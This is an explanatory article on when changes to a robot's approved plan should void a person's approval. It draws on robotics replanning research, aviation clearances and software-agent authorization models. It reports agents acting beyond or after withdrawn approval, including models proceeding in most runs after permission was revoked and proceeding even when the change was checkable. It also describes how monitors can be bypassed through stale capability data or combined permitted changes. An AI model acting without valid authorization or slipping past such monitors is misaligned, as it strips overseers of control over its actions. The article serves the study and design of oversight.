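# When a Robot Replans: Which Changes Void a Person's Approval of Its Plan

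## How robots change an approved plan while carrying it out

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language usually turns them into a plan before it moves. The plan is a sequence of subgoals (intermediate results such as "jug is in the sink"), along with the objects, tools and routes for reaching them. In a home, hospital or factory, a person called the approver may review the plan and permit the robot to run it. The approved plan is the sequence the approver saw and permitted.

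A room seldom matches a robot's plan for long. A cup slips, a chair stands in the way, or the cloth is not on its hook, and the software changes the plan or makes a new one in the middle of the job. Roboticists call this replanning. A deviation is any difference between the approved plan and the robot's current one. Deviations range from trivial changes to a different job altogether, and it is hard to say which should void the approval, meaning that the robot needs a new one before it can continue. Aviation has long had rules for pilots who need to leave a cleared route, and manufacturing has long had them for engineers who alter a signed-off design. The rules for robots that plan with language models are still being developed.

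### The layers of a current robot

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a closed cabinet. Deciding to open the cabinet first is task planning, finding a path for the arm is motion planning, and regulating grip force is control. The example comes from *Agentic Robotics* (2026), Hu, Zhou and colleagues' survey of robots that choose and revise their own steps.

Current robots tend to divide these decisions among three layers of programs. In the top layer, a language model, or a vision-language model (which takes camera images as well as text), sets the subgoals. The middle layer consists of skills, which are reusable behaviours such as grasping a cup or opening a drawer. Engineers write some skills by hand. Others come from a learned policy, often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In the bottom layer, a fast controller keeps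 the arm on its path and, in a humanoid, keeps the robot on its feet. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these layers System 2, System 1 and System 0.

The layers run at very different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02* describes the robot maker Figure's own humanoid. Its top layer works slowly on goals, its middle layer issues joint targets 200 times a second, and its bottom layer runs 1,000 times a second. Other makers sell or publish the layers separately. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July, plans tasks that last several minutes. Whichever action model is used beneath it then controls the movement, as Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

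How much of a plan a person can approve depends on what one layer passes to the next. Some top layers pass down text, a path or points on an image, all of which a person or a checking program can read. Others pass a latent vector, a list of numbers that only the receiving network can interpret. According to Qin and colleagues, latent vectors carry more information than text or waypoints but are harder to inspect. Helix 02 uses latent vectors, so an approver could read "Carry the bowls to the counter" but not the numbers generated from it.

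Even a readable instruction leaves much of the robot's movement undecided. In Agentic GR00T 2, one of the systems in Qin and colleagues' survey, the upper layer chooses an arm, gives a short instruction, and marks on the camera image where to grasp and where to let go. The learned policy below it chooses the grip, the approach and the movement between the two points. Someone who approved the upper layer's output would have approved only the arm, the instruction and the two points.

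### Where a person's approval enters

People usually approve a robot's plan at the top layer, before the robot moves. In *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a user types a request such as "Clean up the table by putting everything in the box", and a language model turns it into a list of actions. The user watches a simulated copy of the robot carry out the list, steps through it, and changes the wording, the order or individual positions. Once satisfied, the user runs the plan on the physical robot, a pair of arms at a table. Thirty-five people tried the system on kitchen tasks such as setting the table. They felt more in control and had a clearer idea of what the robot would do than with a version that hid the plan.

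The upper level of the SHRIMP list shows "pick and place" as one line, and the lower level shows it as nine: seven arm movements, one closing of the gripper and one opening. A person who approves the upper level has approved the nine steps only in the sense that they could have looked at them.

A person can also approve a robot's actions one step at a time. In *ProVox* (2025), by Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, a robot helping to pack lunch bags proposes its next action aloud, for instance "Should I pack the Skittles next?", and the person answers yes. Users can set the size of each step. In the paper's illustration, a wary user splits packing into a reach and a separate placement to see the grasp before the object moves. Each approval covers a few seconds of work, which leaves the robot little room to depart from it, but someone has to be there to give it every time. A person who approves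 a whole plan at the start can walk away, but that approval has to last for minutes, during which the plan can change.

### Replanning step by step

The loop of acting, checking the result and replanning goes back to Inner Monologue (2022), according to *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025). Inner Monologue returned control to its planner, a language model, after each skill. It added reports of success and failure and new descriptions of the scene to the model's prompt so that the model could replan.

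A planner is closed-loop if it produces at least one more plan after the first, using updated information. Wang and colleagues found that systems in the literature replan either after every action or only when an action fails or needs intervention. Hu and colleagues add a third option, replanning after a set interval, when the planner may choose the same skill again. Language-model planners typically write out the whole plan each time, from the current state to the end of the task.

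Before a robot can change its plan, it has to notice that something is wrong. In an experiment in *PLanAR* (2026), a robot had to put three fruits into a bowl, and a person took the second fruit out of its gripper and returned it to the table. Two planners that did not check results carried on as though the robot were still holding the fruit.

Checking needs a written expectation. In the framework that Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybo-Waiter*, a vision-language model writes each subgoal as a structured entry. The entry names the object and the destination, the conditions that must hold before the robot starts, the conditions that count as success, a time limit and a number of retries. A camera that records colour and depth supplies the observation. Software outlines every object the entry mentions, estimates its position and size, and tests the conditions against those estimates.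 One bad frame should not settle the matter, so a condition *p* counts as satisfied at time *t* only if it held in each of the last *n* frames:

$$\mathrm{sat}(p,t)=\prod_{u=t-n+1}^{t}\mathrm{eval}(p,u)$$

Here eval is 1 if the condition holds in a frame and 0 otherwise. In a sample entry for tidying a desk, the robot may start once the cup has been visible for 3 frames, and it succeeds once the cup has rested on the table for 10 frames. It has 30 seconds and two retries.

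The sample entry also has a mismatch between the cup's destination, which is "container", and the success condition, which refers only to the table. A cup that never left the table could therefore pass. An approver could easily miss this and approve a destination that the robot doesn't check.

If a starting condition does not hold, the software marks the subgoal as blocked. If time runs out or a safety condition is violated, it marks the subgoal as failed. If the camera evidence is poor, it raises a separate uncertainty flag. Any of the three can start a recovery.

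The mildest recovery is to look again, from another angle or after a pause. The software can also search for the object again using a revised description, which Ren and colleagues call re-grounding. It can adjust the skill by switching to another kind of movement, changing the tolerance at the target, or slightly correcting the hand's position, or it can insert corrective subgoals into the remaining plan. The software chooses among these four responses based on the type of failure and need not try them in order, so an obstacle in front of the sink could lead straight to a new subgoal. After any of these responses, the robot tries the subgoal again. Once the retries run out, the planner writes an updated plan and keeps only the subgoals already complete.

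For an approver, this sequence runs roughly from changes that leave the plan intact to changes that may keep only its goal. Re-grounding is the awkward case because it looks harmless but can change which object the robot uses. The software checks the scene again and picks the best-scoring candidate in view, so the word "jug" can stay in the plan but now refer to a different jug.

Ren and colleagues tested the system on a real humanoid in a cluttered office. It tidied a desk in 7 of 10 attempts with the checking software on and 5 of 10 with it off. The counts were 8 and 6 for sorting objects into containers, and 9 and 7 for fetching someone a drink. Two extra successes in ten attempts is weak evidence on any one task, though the difference is in the same direction on all three. The researchers only turned the checking software on or off as a whole, so the results don't show how much each kind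 of recovery contributed.

When a robot replans in full, the new plan may break a rule the old one kept. Wang and colleagues measured this with three vision-language models from 2025, on tabletop tasks in which some objects had to move before others. In all 12 combinations of model and task, replanning after a failed action raised the share of trials in which every object reached its place, by 21.7% on average. It did not clearly improve compliance with the ordering rules. Planners whose prompt included their previous plan introduced fewer new violations in 21 of 24 comparisons, but in 16 of the 24 they were less likely to repair a violation already in that plan.

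A revised plan tends to stay close to the plan it started from, which can help or hurt. If a planner always starts from its own latest version rather than the approved plan, it can move further from the approved plan with each revision, even though no single change is large enough to notice.

### If, when and where to revise a running plan

Rewriting everything is not the only option. Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, break a revision into three decisions. Their system, ROBUST-TAMP, deals with cases in which nothing has gone wrong: the robot opens a container, as planned, and finds something inside that the plan does not cover. (TAMP stands for task and motion planning, the joint choice of steps and of movements that can carry them out.)

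The first decision is whether to revise at all. An object *o* that the robot sees or remembers leads to a revision only if

$$\neg\mathrm{covered}(o)\wedge\big[(\mathrm{task}(o)\wedge\neg\mathrm{done}(o))\vee(\neg\mathrm{task}(o)\wedge\mathrm{blocks}(o))\big]$$

For an object to trigger a revision, the remaining plan must not already deal with it. The object must also either belong to the task and still need something done to it, or not belong to the task and block a spot that a pending step needs. For example, a phone triggers a revision if it lies where a mug has to go, but not if it lies in another corner of the box.

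Because the model is slow, the software lets the robot keep working while the model writes a correction. It reserves the objects and places that the correction may involve, and holds back only the pending actions that use any of them. In one recorded trial at a simulated grill, the model took 142 seconds to write a correction. The robot finished its two independent actions in 7.5 seconds and then had to wait for the correction.

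Finally, the robot decides where to insert the correction in the plan. If a pending step would fail or violate a procedure without the correction, the correction is urgent and the robot puts it at the front. Otherwise, the robot puts it after a chosen later step or at the end. The pending steps stay in the same order.

ROBUST-TAMP completed 92.1% of 140 simulated trials, spread over 14 kitchen and grill set-ups. The best of the four other planners, an adaptation of Inner Monologue, completed 45.0%. The comparison somewhat favored ROBUST-TAMP, because it received three worked examples for the grill tasks while the others received two, and one of the others could not represent cooking. On the kitchen tasks, for which no system received examples, the gap was still wide, at 94.4% to 64.4%.

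Vijayakumar and colleagues also changed single parts of the system on seven of the set-ups, with 40 kitchen trials and 30 grill trials for each version:

| Version | Kitchen success | Grill success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Revise for every newly visible object | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Always put the correction first | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Always put the correction last | 52.5% | 30.0% |
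| Rewrite the whole remaining plan | 75.0% | 56.7% |

Inserting a correction worked better than rewriting the remaining plan in both settings. Insertions are also easier for a person to approve, because an inserted block is short and leaves the rest of the approved plan visibly intact. The grill results fell sharply when corrections always went first or always went last, so order can matter as much as content. For example, meat that has already cooked must come off before the lid closes again.

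The model's first proposal about urgency was right for only 58.8% of the objects, and much of the final success came from checking and trying again. Of the 140 trials, 96 had at least one recorded failure, and 85 of those still ended with the task complete. The team also built the system on a physical arm, but the percentages here all come from simulation.

ROBUST-TAMP never consults a person during this process. It checks whether a revision lets the task finish, but not whether anyone has permitted the change. The robot moves the phone because it is in the way, even though the phone presumably belongs to somebody.

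### Two opposite errors

A rule about when a change voids an approval can fail in two ways. It may keep the approval in force after a change the approver would have refused, so that the robot moves somebody's belongings, or passes close to a person it should have avoided, while the records still show the job as approved. This can hurt someone. The rule may also void the approval at every trivial adjustment, so that the robot stops to ask because a cup is two centimetres from where it was before. These questions waste time, and after enough of them the approver has little reason to read the next one.

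A stricter rule reduces the first error but increases the second, and applying the rule to only one layer of the robot does not avoid this tradeoff. If any difference from the approved plan voided the approval, the lower layers could never run. Helix 02's middle layer, for example, issues 12,000 joint targets a minute that no approver has seen. If only changes to the list of subgoals counted, the rule would be workable but would miss changes of route, grip and object, all of which can happen while the list stays the same.

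Even if the robot asked only about changes to the top layer, its questions would not be rare. ROBUST-TAMP called its model 3.8 times per trial on average, which means nearly three calls after the initial plan in about seven and a half minutes. Some of those later calls were repeat requests after the software had rejected a proposal, which an approver would not need to see. There were therefore fewer real changes than calls, but the jobs were short, with at most three hidden objects each and none in two of the 14 set-ups.

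Later proposals try to avoid both errors by setting two limits on an approval. The effect ceiling is the full set of effects the approval can ever permit. The transition envelope is a list, made in advance, of the kinds of change that don't void the approval. A monitor outside the planner blocks anything beyond these limits.

### A kitchen robot and six deviations

In the invented example used throughout, a kitchen robot in a care home has approval only to fetch a cloth, wipe the table, carry an empty 0.3 kg plastic jug to the sink, rinse the jug and put it in the rack. The robot must stay at least 1.0 m from residents the whole time. A staff member approved the plan after seeing the subgoals in that order, along with the objects, the tool and the route.

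Partway through, the robot's software arrives at one of the following deviations. Each is a separate case.

1. A chair stands on the approved route, and the robot intends to make a 0.3 m detour round it. The subgoals, objects and tool stay as they were.
2. The robot intends to take a route on the other side of the table, which passes 0.5 m behind a resident. The list of subgoals stays the same here too.
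3. The robot intends to carry a glass jug of hot tea, weighing 1.4 kg, in place of the empty plastic one. Both are jugs, so re-grounding could bring this about without altering a word of the plan.
4. The robot intends to wipe the table with a scouring pad in place of the cloth. The subgoal, a wiped table, does not change.
5. A resident's walking frame blocks the sink, and the planner inserts a new subgoal: move the frame. ROBUST-TAMP's test would treat the frame just as it treats the phone, as an object outside the task that occupies a place the task needs.
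6. The robot intends to carry the jug to the sink before it wipes the table. Everything on the approved list is still there, in a different order.

The robot's own success checks would barely help tell these cases apart. Conditions such as "table is wiped" and "jug is in the rack" describe the end of the job, and the robot could meet them in any of the six cases, including the one with the tea.

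## Writing down what the approval covers

To sort the six kitchen cases, software has to compare the robot's new plan with something more definite than "yes". The staff member who approved the plan may have agreed to that particular plastic jug, or to any jug on the table. They may or may not mind a detour round a chair. An approval record settles such points in advance by stating what the approver permitted, on what assumptions, with what tolerances and until when. Without one, in practice, the planner that proposed the change has to guess in the middle of the job.

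Software agents that run commands and edit files have already taken actions that their users' approvals didn't cover. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. One product ran a command with arguments it hadn't shown the user who approved it. In another case, the user approved a file transfer on one machine and the transfer ran on a different one.

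The record therefore has to match what the approver saw. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a program that checks the changes an AI agent makes to a database. EffectMatch shows the approver a list of permitted changes and stores that same list as the record. The agent does not help write the list. Zhang and colleagues point out that if it did, the program would only be testing the agent's request against itself.

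A designer can write the record as the exact plan, as the goal alone, or as a bounded set of effects and permitted changes.

### Approving the exact plan

The strictest record contains the plan itself, and any change to the plan voids the approval. EffectMatch comes close to this. It ties an approval to its source, the state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single use. The approval no longer counts if any of these changes, or if the operation's target or value changes.

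This approach is attractive because nobody has to judge which changes matter. A program makes the comparison and gives the same result every time, regardless of the planner's reasons for the change. On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct run and blocked every incorrect change tested.

This method works better for databases than for kitchens, because an invoice is either pending or paid, while a robot's arm never follows exactly the same path twice. EffectMatch also runs the operation provisionally on databases that allow it, compares the result with the approval, and undoes the operation if they differ. A robot can't undo a spill, so its software has to compare a forecast of the result with the approval before the arm moves.

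Exact matching also stops a lot of harmless work. Zhang and Zhang (2026) compare several authorization rules in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* and conclude that a rule of this kind detects every change but rejects many benign ones. In the kitchen, all six deviations would void the approval, including the 0.3 m detour round the chair. If the record holds only the plan's wording, the rule can still miss the swap to the glass jug of hot tea, because the wording stays the same.

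A less strict approach is to penalize changes instead of forbidding them. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models an agent whose plan has broken down and which can repair the plan, write a new one, or give up, for instance by handing the problem to a person. The model applies a penalty, called a "stability price," for each unit of distance between the old plan and the revision, partly because human overseers may have approved the old plan. This penalty should reduce needless changes and therefore needless questions. But a large enough gain outweighs it, so a robot with only this rule would pass close behind a resident if the shortcut saved enough time. The penalty can therefore supplement an approval record but not replace it.

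### Approving only the goal

At the other extreme, the record might state only the goal, "the table is wiped, and the jug is clean and in the rack", and leave the means to the robot. There is a good case for this, since a staff member knows what they want done but has little basis for judging an arm's path. The plan they would be approving is also incomplete. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that people usually give an agent a goal, and that the agent often learns which resources it needs only after seeing intermediate results. With a goal-only approval, the robot would never stop to ask about a chair.

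Approving only the goal is a problem because two routes to the same goal can have very different effects. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant has to write a report from approved records. It could process those records on the user's own system, or it could retrieve a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans produce a good report, but a person who permitted the first has not necessarily permitted the second. In the kitchen example, none of the six deviations would void a goal-only approval.

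Checking afterwards that the job succeeded does not solve this. In three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew an account holder's permission just before AI agents changed the account, without notifying the agents. Four of the five models completed all three tasks and received full marks each time, because the benchmark checks only the final state of the database.

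### The air traffic clearance

Aviation has long used approvals that set bounds and leave some choices within them. *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual for pilots, describes an air traffic clearance as permission for an aircraft to proceed through controlled airspace under specified conditions. Controllers issue a clearance to prevent collisions between known aircraft, and they base it on known traffic and airport conditions. It does not permit a pilot to break any other rule. It also does not protect against aircraft the controller is unaware of, so the pilot must watch for them when the weather allows.

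A clearance normally includes a clearance limit, the point the aircraft may fly to. This is usually the destination airport but can be a point along the way. The clearance also covers the departure procedure, the route and the altitude, with instructions for holding if the controller expects a delay. Pilots flying on instruments should write the clearance down, since it may differ from the flight plan they filed.

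The article *Is Busting a Void Time A BIG Deal?*, in the magazine Flying, gives a typical clearance for an airport without a control tower. The controller clears an aircraft to a destination, flying the runway heading up to 2,000 feet and "then as filed". The pilot is to climb to 5,000 feet and can expect 10,000 feet ten minutes after departure. The controller gives the clearance at 16:20, and it is void if the aircraft has not taken off by 16:30. If it becomes void, the pilot must tell the controller by 16:40 what they intend to do.

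"As filed" approves the route by pointing to a document, which saves time on the radio but carries some risk. According to the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), the phrase covers the filed route but not the altitude. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Departure Procedures*, a pilot must not accept this short form if the pilot or the airline has changed the route or destination since filing. Approving a plan by reference is reliable only if both sides are sure they have the same version, and the same is true when a staff member taps "approve" on a plan that the robot has since rewritten.

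A clearance can give the pilot specific freedoms. Controllers normally tell pilots to "maintain" an altitude. If the controller says "cruise" instead, the pilot may climb, descend or level off anywhere from the minimum altitude for instrument flight up to the altitude in the clearance. But a pilot who has begun to descend and reported leaving an altitude needs another clearance to return to it.

The phrase "at pilot's discretion" works in a similar way. The FAA's 2015 edition of *Section 4* gives the example "United Four Seventeen, descend at pilot's discretion, maintain six thousand." The pilot may choose when to start down and how fast to descend, and may pause at altitudes in between, but may not return to an altitude after leaving it. Without the phrase, the pilot would have to start down on receiving the instruction.

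Freedom to change one item in a plan does not extend to the others. A pilot who may choose when to descend must still follow the route. Except in an emergency, the pilot must get an amended clearance before departing from any provision of the current one. With this default, the controller only has to list the pilot's freedoms, not every possible departure from the plan.

Coded departure routes handle foreseeable changes. When weather or congestion closes a filed route, the controller can move a participating crew to another by reading out an eight-character code, such as PITORDN1 for an alternative route from Pittsburgh to Chicago. The routes are updated every 56 days, and crews have to check that theirs are current. Even though the route is agreed in advance, the crew can't switch to it until the controller gives the code. A robot's record could list some alternatives that might need a quick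 confirmation and others that the robot could adopt without asking.

When the void time in Flying's example passes, the pilot loses the authority to depart on instruments, but the clearance and the flight plan remain, according to the FAA's glossary. The time limit in effect suspends the approval, because the pilot needs a new release from the controller but not a new clearance. Controllers can also issue a clearance with the words "hold for release", which means the pilot may not use it to take off until the controller gives a release time or further instructions.

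A care home cannot copy all of this. Pilots and controllers train on the same definitions, so two or three words can carry a precise meaning. The pilot also has final authority over the aircraft and is expected to refuse a clearance that would endanger it. A robot's planner has neither the training nor the responsibility, so an entry such as "take a sensible detour" would leave the decision to the software that the approval should limit. The entry needs a number that another program can check.

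### A ceiling on effects and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang built a mathematical model of bounded approval for software agents that keep changing during a long job by adding tools, storing new instructions or handing work to other agents. The problem, which they call authorization continuity, is whether an approval given to an earlier version of the agent, or for an earlier stage of the task, is still valid.

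When giving approval, the user fixes the effect ceiling, *B*, and the transition envelope, *M*. The user also sets an initial active authority, *P*₀, which is the part of the ceiling the agent may use at the start.

The active authority can then grow or shrink as the job goes on. At time *t* the agent's software proposes a set of effects, and a monitor outside the agent keeps only those under the ceiling:

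$$P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap B$$

Suppose the kitchen robot's ceiling includes wiping the table and carrying the empty plastic jug. If the software proposes carrying both that jug and the glass jug of tea, the intersection contains only the empty jug. The monitor can work this out without judging anything about tea or asking anyone. The software may give up authority at any time, but it can gain more, even under the ceiling, only by meeting conditions the user set in advance.

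The other test concerns the changes themselves. If λ₁, …, λₖ are the kinds of change that the monitor has observed since the user gave the approval, then the approval is alive only if

$$\lambda_i \in M \quad \text{for every } i = 1,\ldots,k$$

Before each action, the monitor checks that the approval is still in force and that all the action's requested effects are in *P*ₜ. It also checks any limits on the number of actions or on handing work to others, and any conditions about the goal or the stage of the task.

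An approval can fail the second test even when every effect stays under the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that switches to a model from another provider. Its tools and permissions are the same, but it is no longer the agent that the user assessed. Suppose the kitchen robot's maker installs a new grasping model halfway through the job. The robot still only wipes, carries and rinses, but the staff member gave approval after months of watching the old model handle jugs and has never seen the new one hold anything. Unless the envelope includes a change of grasping model, the monitor suspends the approval before the next action.

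Even a permitted change, such as a detour, might lead the software to propose an effect above the ceiling. The monitor then removes that effect and leaves the rest of the approval in force.

Because the test covers every change since the approval, reversing a change does not by itself restore the approval. If the maker puts the old grasping model back, the approval stays suspended until a person decides. The envelope must also stay fixed. Otherwise the software could shrink it later and void an approval because of a change that was allowed when it happened.

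Good performance cannot raise the ceiling either. A robot that has carried fifty jugs without a spill may unlock more of the authority the user already granted, but only the user can grant more. Zhang and Zhang caution that if an agent can produce the evidence that unlocks more authority, a faulty or hijacked agent could unlock everything up to the ceiling. The guaranteed limit is therefore the ceiling, however little authority is active at a given moment. An approver should set the ceiling at a level they would accept in full, even if they expect the robot never to reach it.

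### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang's main theorem is about what they call non-amplification: changes to the agent cannot enlarge what the user permitted. It distinguishes between the effects that an action requests and those that it produces. Write Req(*a*) for the effects that the monitor verifies in the request for action *a*, and Eff(*S*, *a*) for the effects that follow when the action runs in state *S*. The theorem has four assumptions:

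- Every protected effect (one that the approval is meant to control) passes through the monitor.
- An action never produces an effect beyond those in its verified request, so Eff(*Sₜ*, *aₜ*) ⊆ Req(*aₜ*).
- All active authority, including any that the agent hands to another agent, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

If these hold, every protected effect lies within at least one ceiling that the user issued. For an action under an approval with ceiling *B*, the proof is a single chain:

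$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a_t)\subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a_t)\subseteq P_t\subseteq B$$

The first link is the second assumption, the middle one is the monitor's check, and the last follows from the intersection with *B*.

A more detailed version of the theorem derives the third assumption from the rules that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has and that the chain of delegation must be finite. It also requires each action to have a single approval that justifies it. It replaces the second assumption with a requirement that the monitor never underestimate what the agent can do. Zhang and Zhang show that the guarantee fails without this requirement. In their example, an agent gains a network tool, but the monitor's information is not updated. The agent then requests to run a local test, which the monitor allows, but the results go out over the network. The monitor has applied its rule correctly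 to outdated information about what the agent can do, and the agent can repeat the action without limit.

The tea is the same kind of failure. The planner requests "carry jug", and the monitor verifies this as carrying an empty plastic jug of 0.3 kg. If the robot's hand closes on the glass jug, the effect is outside the request, so the first link of the chain fails and the theorem no longer applies. The assumption that effects stay within the request is harder to satisfy for a robot than for software, because a database command has a defined result, while the result of a grasp depends on friction, lighting and how full the jug is. Planners don't request spills, so a robot's monitor would have to count likely accidents as part of the request, or measure the object before the arm lifts it.

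Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem is only about the boundary. It does not establish that an action serves the user's purpose or that the user would accept the agent in its present form. It also deals with effects one at a time. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a secret and to send messages, and so may be able to disclose the secret. Similarly, the kitchen robot has to put water in the jug to rinse it, and it is also allowed to carry the jug. A ceiling that permits both effects without further conditions would let the robot carry a full jug of water across the dining room.

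Changes that are each permitted can also combine to do something the person never approved. In software, adding a component and then editing a setting may each be harmless, but together they can open a network connection that the user never allowed. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open. They also have not measured how often approvals would lapse under their rules or how often people would have to renew them.

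### Approvals that go stale while the plan stays the same

An approval can also fail when neither the robot nor its plan has changed. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an agent with permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. Before the agent acts, the company blocks the vendor. The invoice, the amount and the command are the same, but the company would no longer agree to the payment. EffectMatch refuses the action because the approval was given for an earlier state of the task.

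An approval depends on facts outside the request that the approver took for granted, which Santos-Grueiro calls its premises. The request's target and content, by contrast, can be compared with the approval directly. In 5 of the 17 advisories, an approval stayed in force after a premise changed. For example, a user approved running a script by name, someone rewrote the script, and the product ran the new version under the old approval.

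Suppose that, after the staff member approves the kitchen plan, a colleague pours hot water into the plastic jug. The robot is still about to carry the approved jug along the approved route to the approved sink, so comparing its plan with the approved one would find no deviation. The software can catch the problem only if the record includes the assumption that the jug is empty and something checks that it still is.

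Some robot planners, such as the one Hu and colleagues describe, test preconditions before each step. But a precondition is usually something the step needs to work, such as a visible jug and a free hand. Both tests would pass even if the jug held hot water, which the person might not have approved. The approver's assumptions need their own entries because they concern whether the step is both possible and acceptable.

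Santos-Grueiro's experiments with five language models suggest that leaving these checks to the planner would be unwise. Each model had 36 runs in which somebody withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The prompt permitted the action only while the approval and its conditions still held. With no signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice arrived with the result of an earlier step, those counts fell to 1 and 0. Claude Fable 5 acted without authority in 17 of 22 runs without a notice and 0 of 23 with one, excluding runs its provider refused. Two smaller models improved less, from 34 to 10 and from 26 to 15.

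Of the 36 changes, 14 would have been visible if the model had checked again with the tools it had. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead anyway in 8 of those 14, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. These were office tasks, and a robot's cameras supply fresh information all the time, but the results still suggest that a planner may have access to the relevant fact and not act on it. A separate program should monitor the assumptions, alert the planner when one fails, and block the action in case the planner carries on.

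Each assumption also has to stay with its own approval. Suppose one staff member permitted the robot to carry hot tea while the dining room was empty, and another later permitted it to cross the room with residents present, carrying an empty jug. If the software checks separately for permission to carry tea and permission to cross the room, it will find both, though nobody agreed to hot tea among the residents. Santos-Grueiro found the same weakness in checks that accept each piece of evidence on its own. He proved that requiring all the evidence to come from one complete approval prevents the problem, provided its issuers are honest and no two approvals share an identifier.

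No sensor can check some assumptions. For example, the staff member may have approved the job because residents don't usually come in before three o'clock. An expiry time on the approval can cover an expectation like that. How long an approval should last depends on what it covers, and exact paths go out of date especially quickly. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) compared the time a path planner took with the time its paths remained valid as the surroundings changed. The path expired before the planner had finished in 0.6% of cases on one map, and in 10.8% and 11.1% on two others. A person approving the path would also need time to read it. It makes more sense to approve a corridor within which the robot can replan than an exact path that may no longer be valid by the time the person approves it.

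### The kitchen robot's approval record

Putting these pieces together gives the following record for the kitchen job. The times, tolerances and alternatives are invented, like the job itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approval | One run of plan version 1 by this robot, with the approver's name and the time, 14:10 |
| Goal | The table is wiped, and the jug is rinsed and in the rack |
| Subgoals | Fetch the cloth, wipe the table, carry the jug to the sink, rinse the jug, put it in the rack, in that order |
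| Objects | The dining table by the window, and the empty 0.3 kg plastic jug now standing on it |
| Tools | The soft cloth on the hook by the sink |
| Route | The route on the approver's screen, with a tolerance of 0.5 m to either side |
| Effect ceiling | Touch only the objects, tools and fittings in this record. Away from the sink, carry no more than 0.4 kg and no container with liquid in it. Stay at least 1.0 m from every resident |
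| Assumptions | The jug is empty when the robot picks it up. The robot can reach the sink without moving anything. The sensors that detect people are working. The robot's software is the version in use at 14:10 |
| Agreed alternatives | If the cloth is not on its hook, take one from the drawer below. If the rack is full, stand the jug on the draining board. If someone is in the way, wait for up to two minutes |
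| Expiry | Start by 14:20. The approval ends at 14:45, or when the job is done if that is sooner |
| Any other change | Hold and ask |

The transition envelope consists of the route tolerance, the agreed alternatives and the rule in the last row. The 0.3 m detour round the chair is within the tolerance, so the robot can take it without asking, but it must still keep 1.0 m from residents.

The monitor blocks any action that would exceed the ceiling. If an assumption fails, or the plan changes in a way the record doesn't list, the monitor suspends the approval and the robot holds. Missing the 14:20 start also suspends the approval, much as a pilot who misses a void time needs a new release but not a new clearance. The approval becomes void at 14:45.

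Some entries overlap on purpose. The weight limit is 0.1 kg above the weight of the empty jug, to allow for measurement error and a few drops of water. But 0.1 kg is also the weight of about 100 ml of hot tea, which is enough to scald someone, so the robot would have to look inside the jug as well as weigh it to confirm that it is empty. The limit on liquid applies only away from the sink, so the robot can fill the jug there to rinse it but cannot carry it away full.

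A good record of an approval is of little use if its limits aren't passed on to the parts of the system that carry out the action. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an assistant to send one summary to an outside contact named Alice. The system records that permission correctly but gives the assistant a credential to send any mail to anyone, so the mail service's check doesn't catch messages the user never approved. The same can happen with a robot if the record specifies an empty plastic jug and the planner passes on only "pick up the jug". The monitor needs the full record, and it has to check the robot's movement as well as the instruction.

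Few care workers would fill in eleven rows before asking a robot to clear a table, and most would stop reading them after a week. Zhang and Zhang suggest leaving the ceiling to the product's presets, the organization's policy or a protocol for the task, but offer no general method for choosing it. A care home might set the ceiling and the usual alternatives once for all table-clearing jobs, then ask staff to confirm only the objects, the route and the time. Each approval would then be quick to read, but a ceiling that has to suit every table and jug will be looser than one written for a particular job.

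## Tests from engineering and software for which changes need fresh approval

Under the last row of its record, the kitchen robot must hold and ask about any change that the record doesn't list. It would have to do this often, because nobody can list everything that might happen in a dining room. A designer therefore needs a general test that lets harmless changes through and sends the rest to a person. Arms contractors, nuclear and chemical plants, medical device makers and software teams already have such tests. Most of these depend on engineers having time to write and read documents, but one of the software tests runs automatically.

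### Replacements that do not count as changes

Engineers often classify a change by whether it affects an item's form, fit or function. Form is the item's shape, size, weight and similar features. Fit is its ability to connect with the things around it, and function is what it does. US military configuration guidance and the industry standard SAE EIA-649 use these criteria to separate major changes from minor ones. A change that affects any of these in an approved design is generally major and needs the customer's approval. Effects on safety or cost can also make a change major. The contractor can usually make a minor change, such as correcting a drawing, without that approval, though the customer may check that the change was correctly classified as minor.

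The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a shorter test for plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Its *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires a written procedure for managing changes to a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Before making any other change, the plant has to consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorize it.

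OSHA (1996) explained in a letter that even an insignificant modification falls under the change procedure unless it is a replacement in kind. But a slight modification may not need the separate safety review before start-up.

The weakness of this test is that it relies on a good specification. If the kitchen record listed only "a jug", the glass jug of hot tea would count as a replacement in kind. The actual entry, "the empty 0.3 kg plastic jug", rules that jug out by material, weight and contents.

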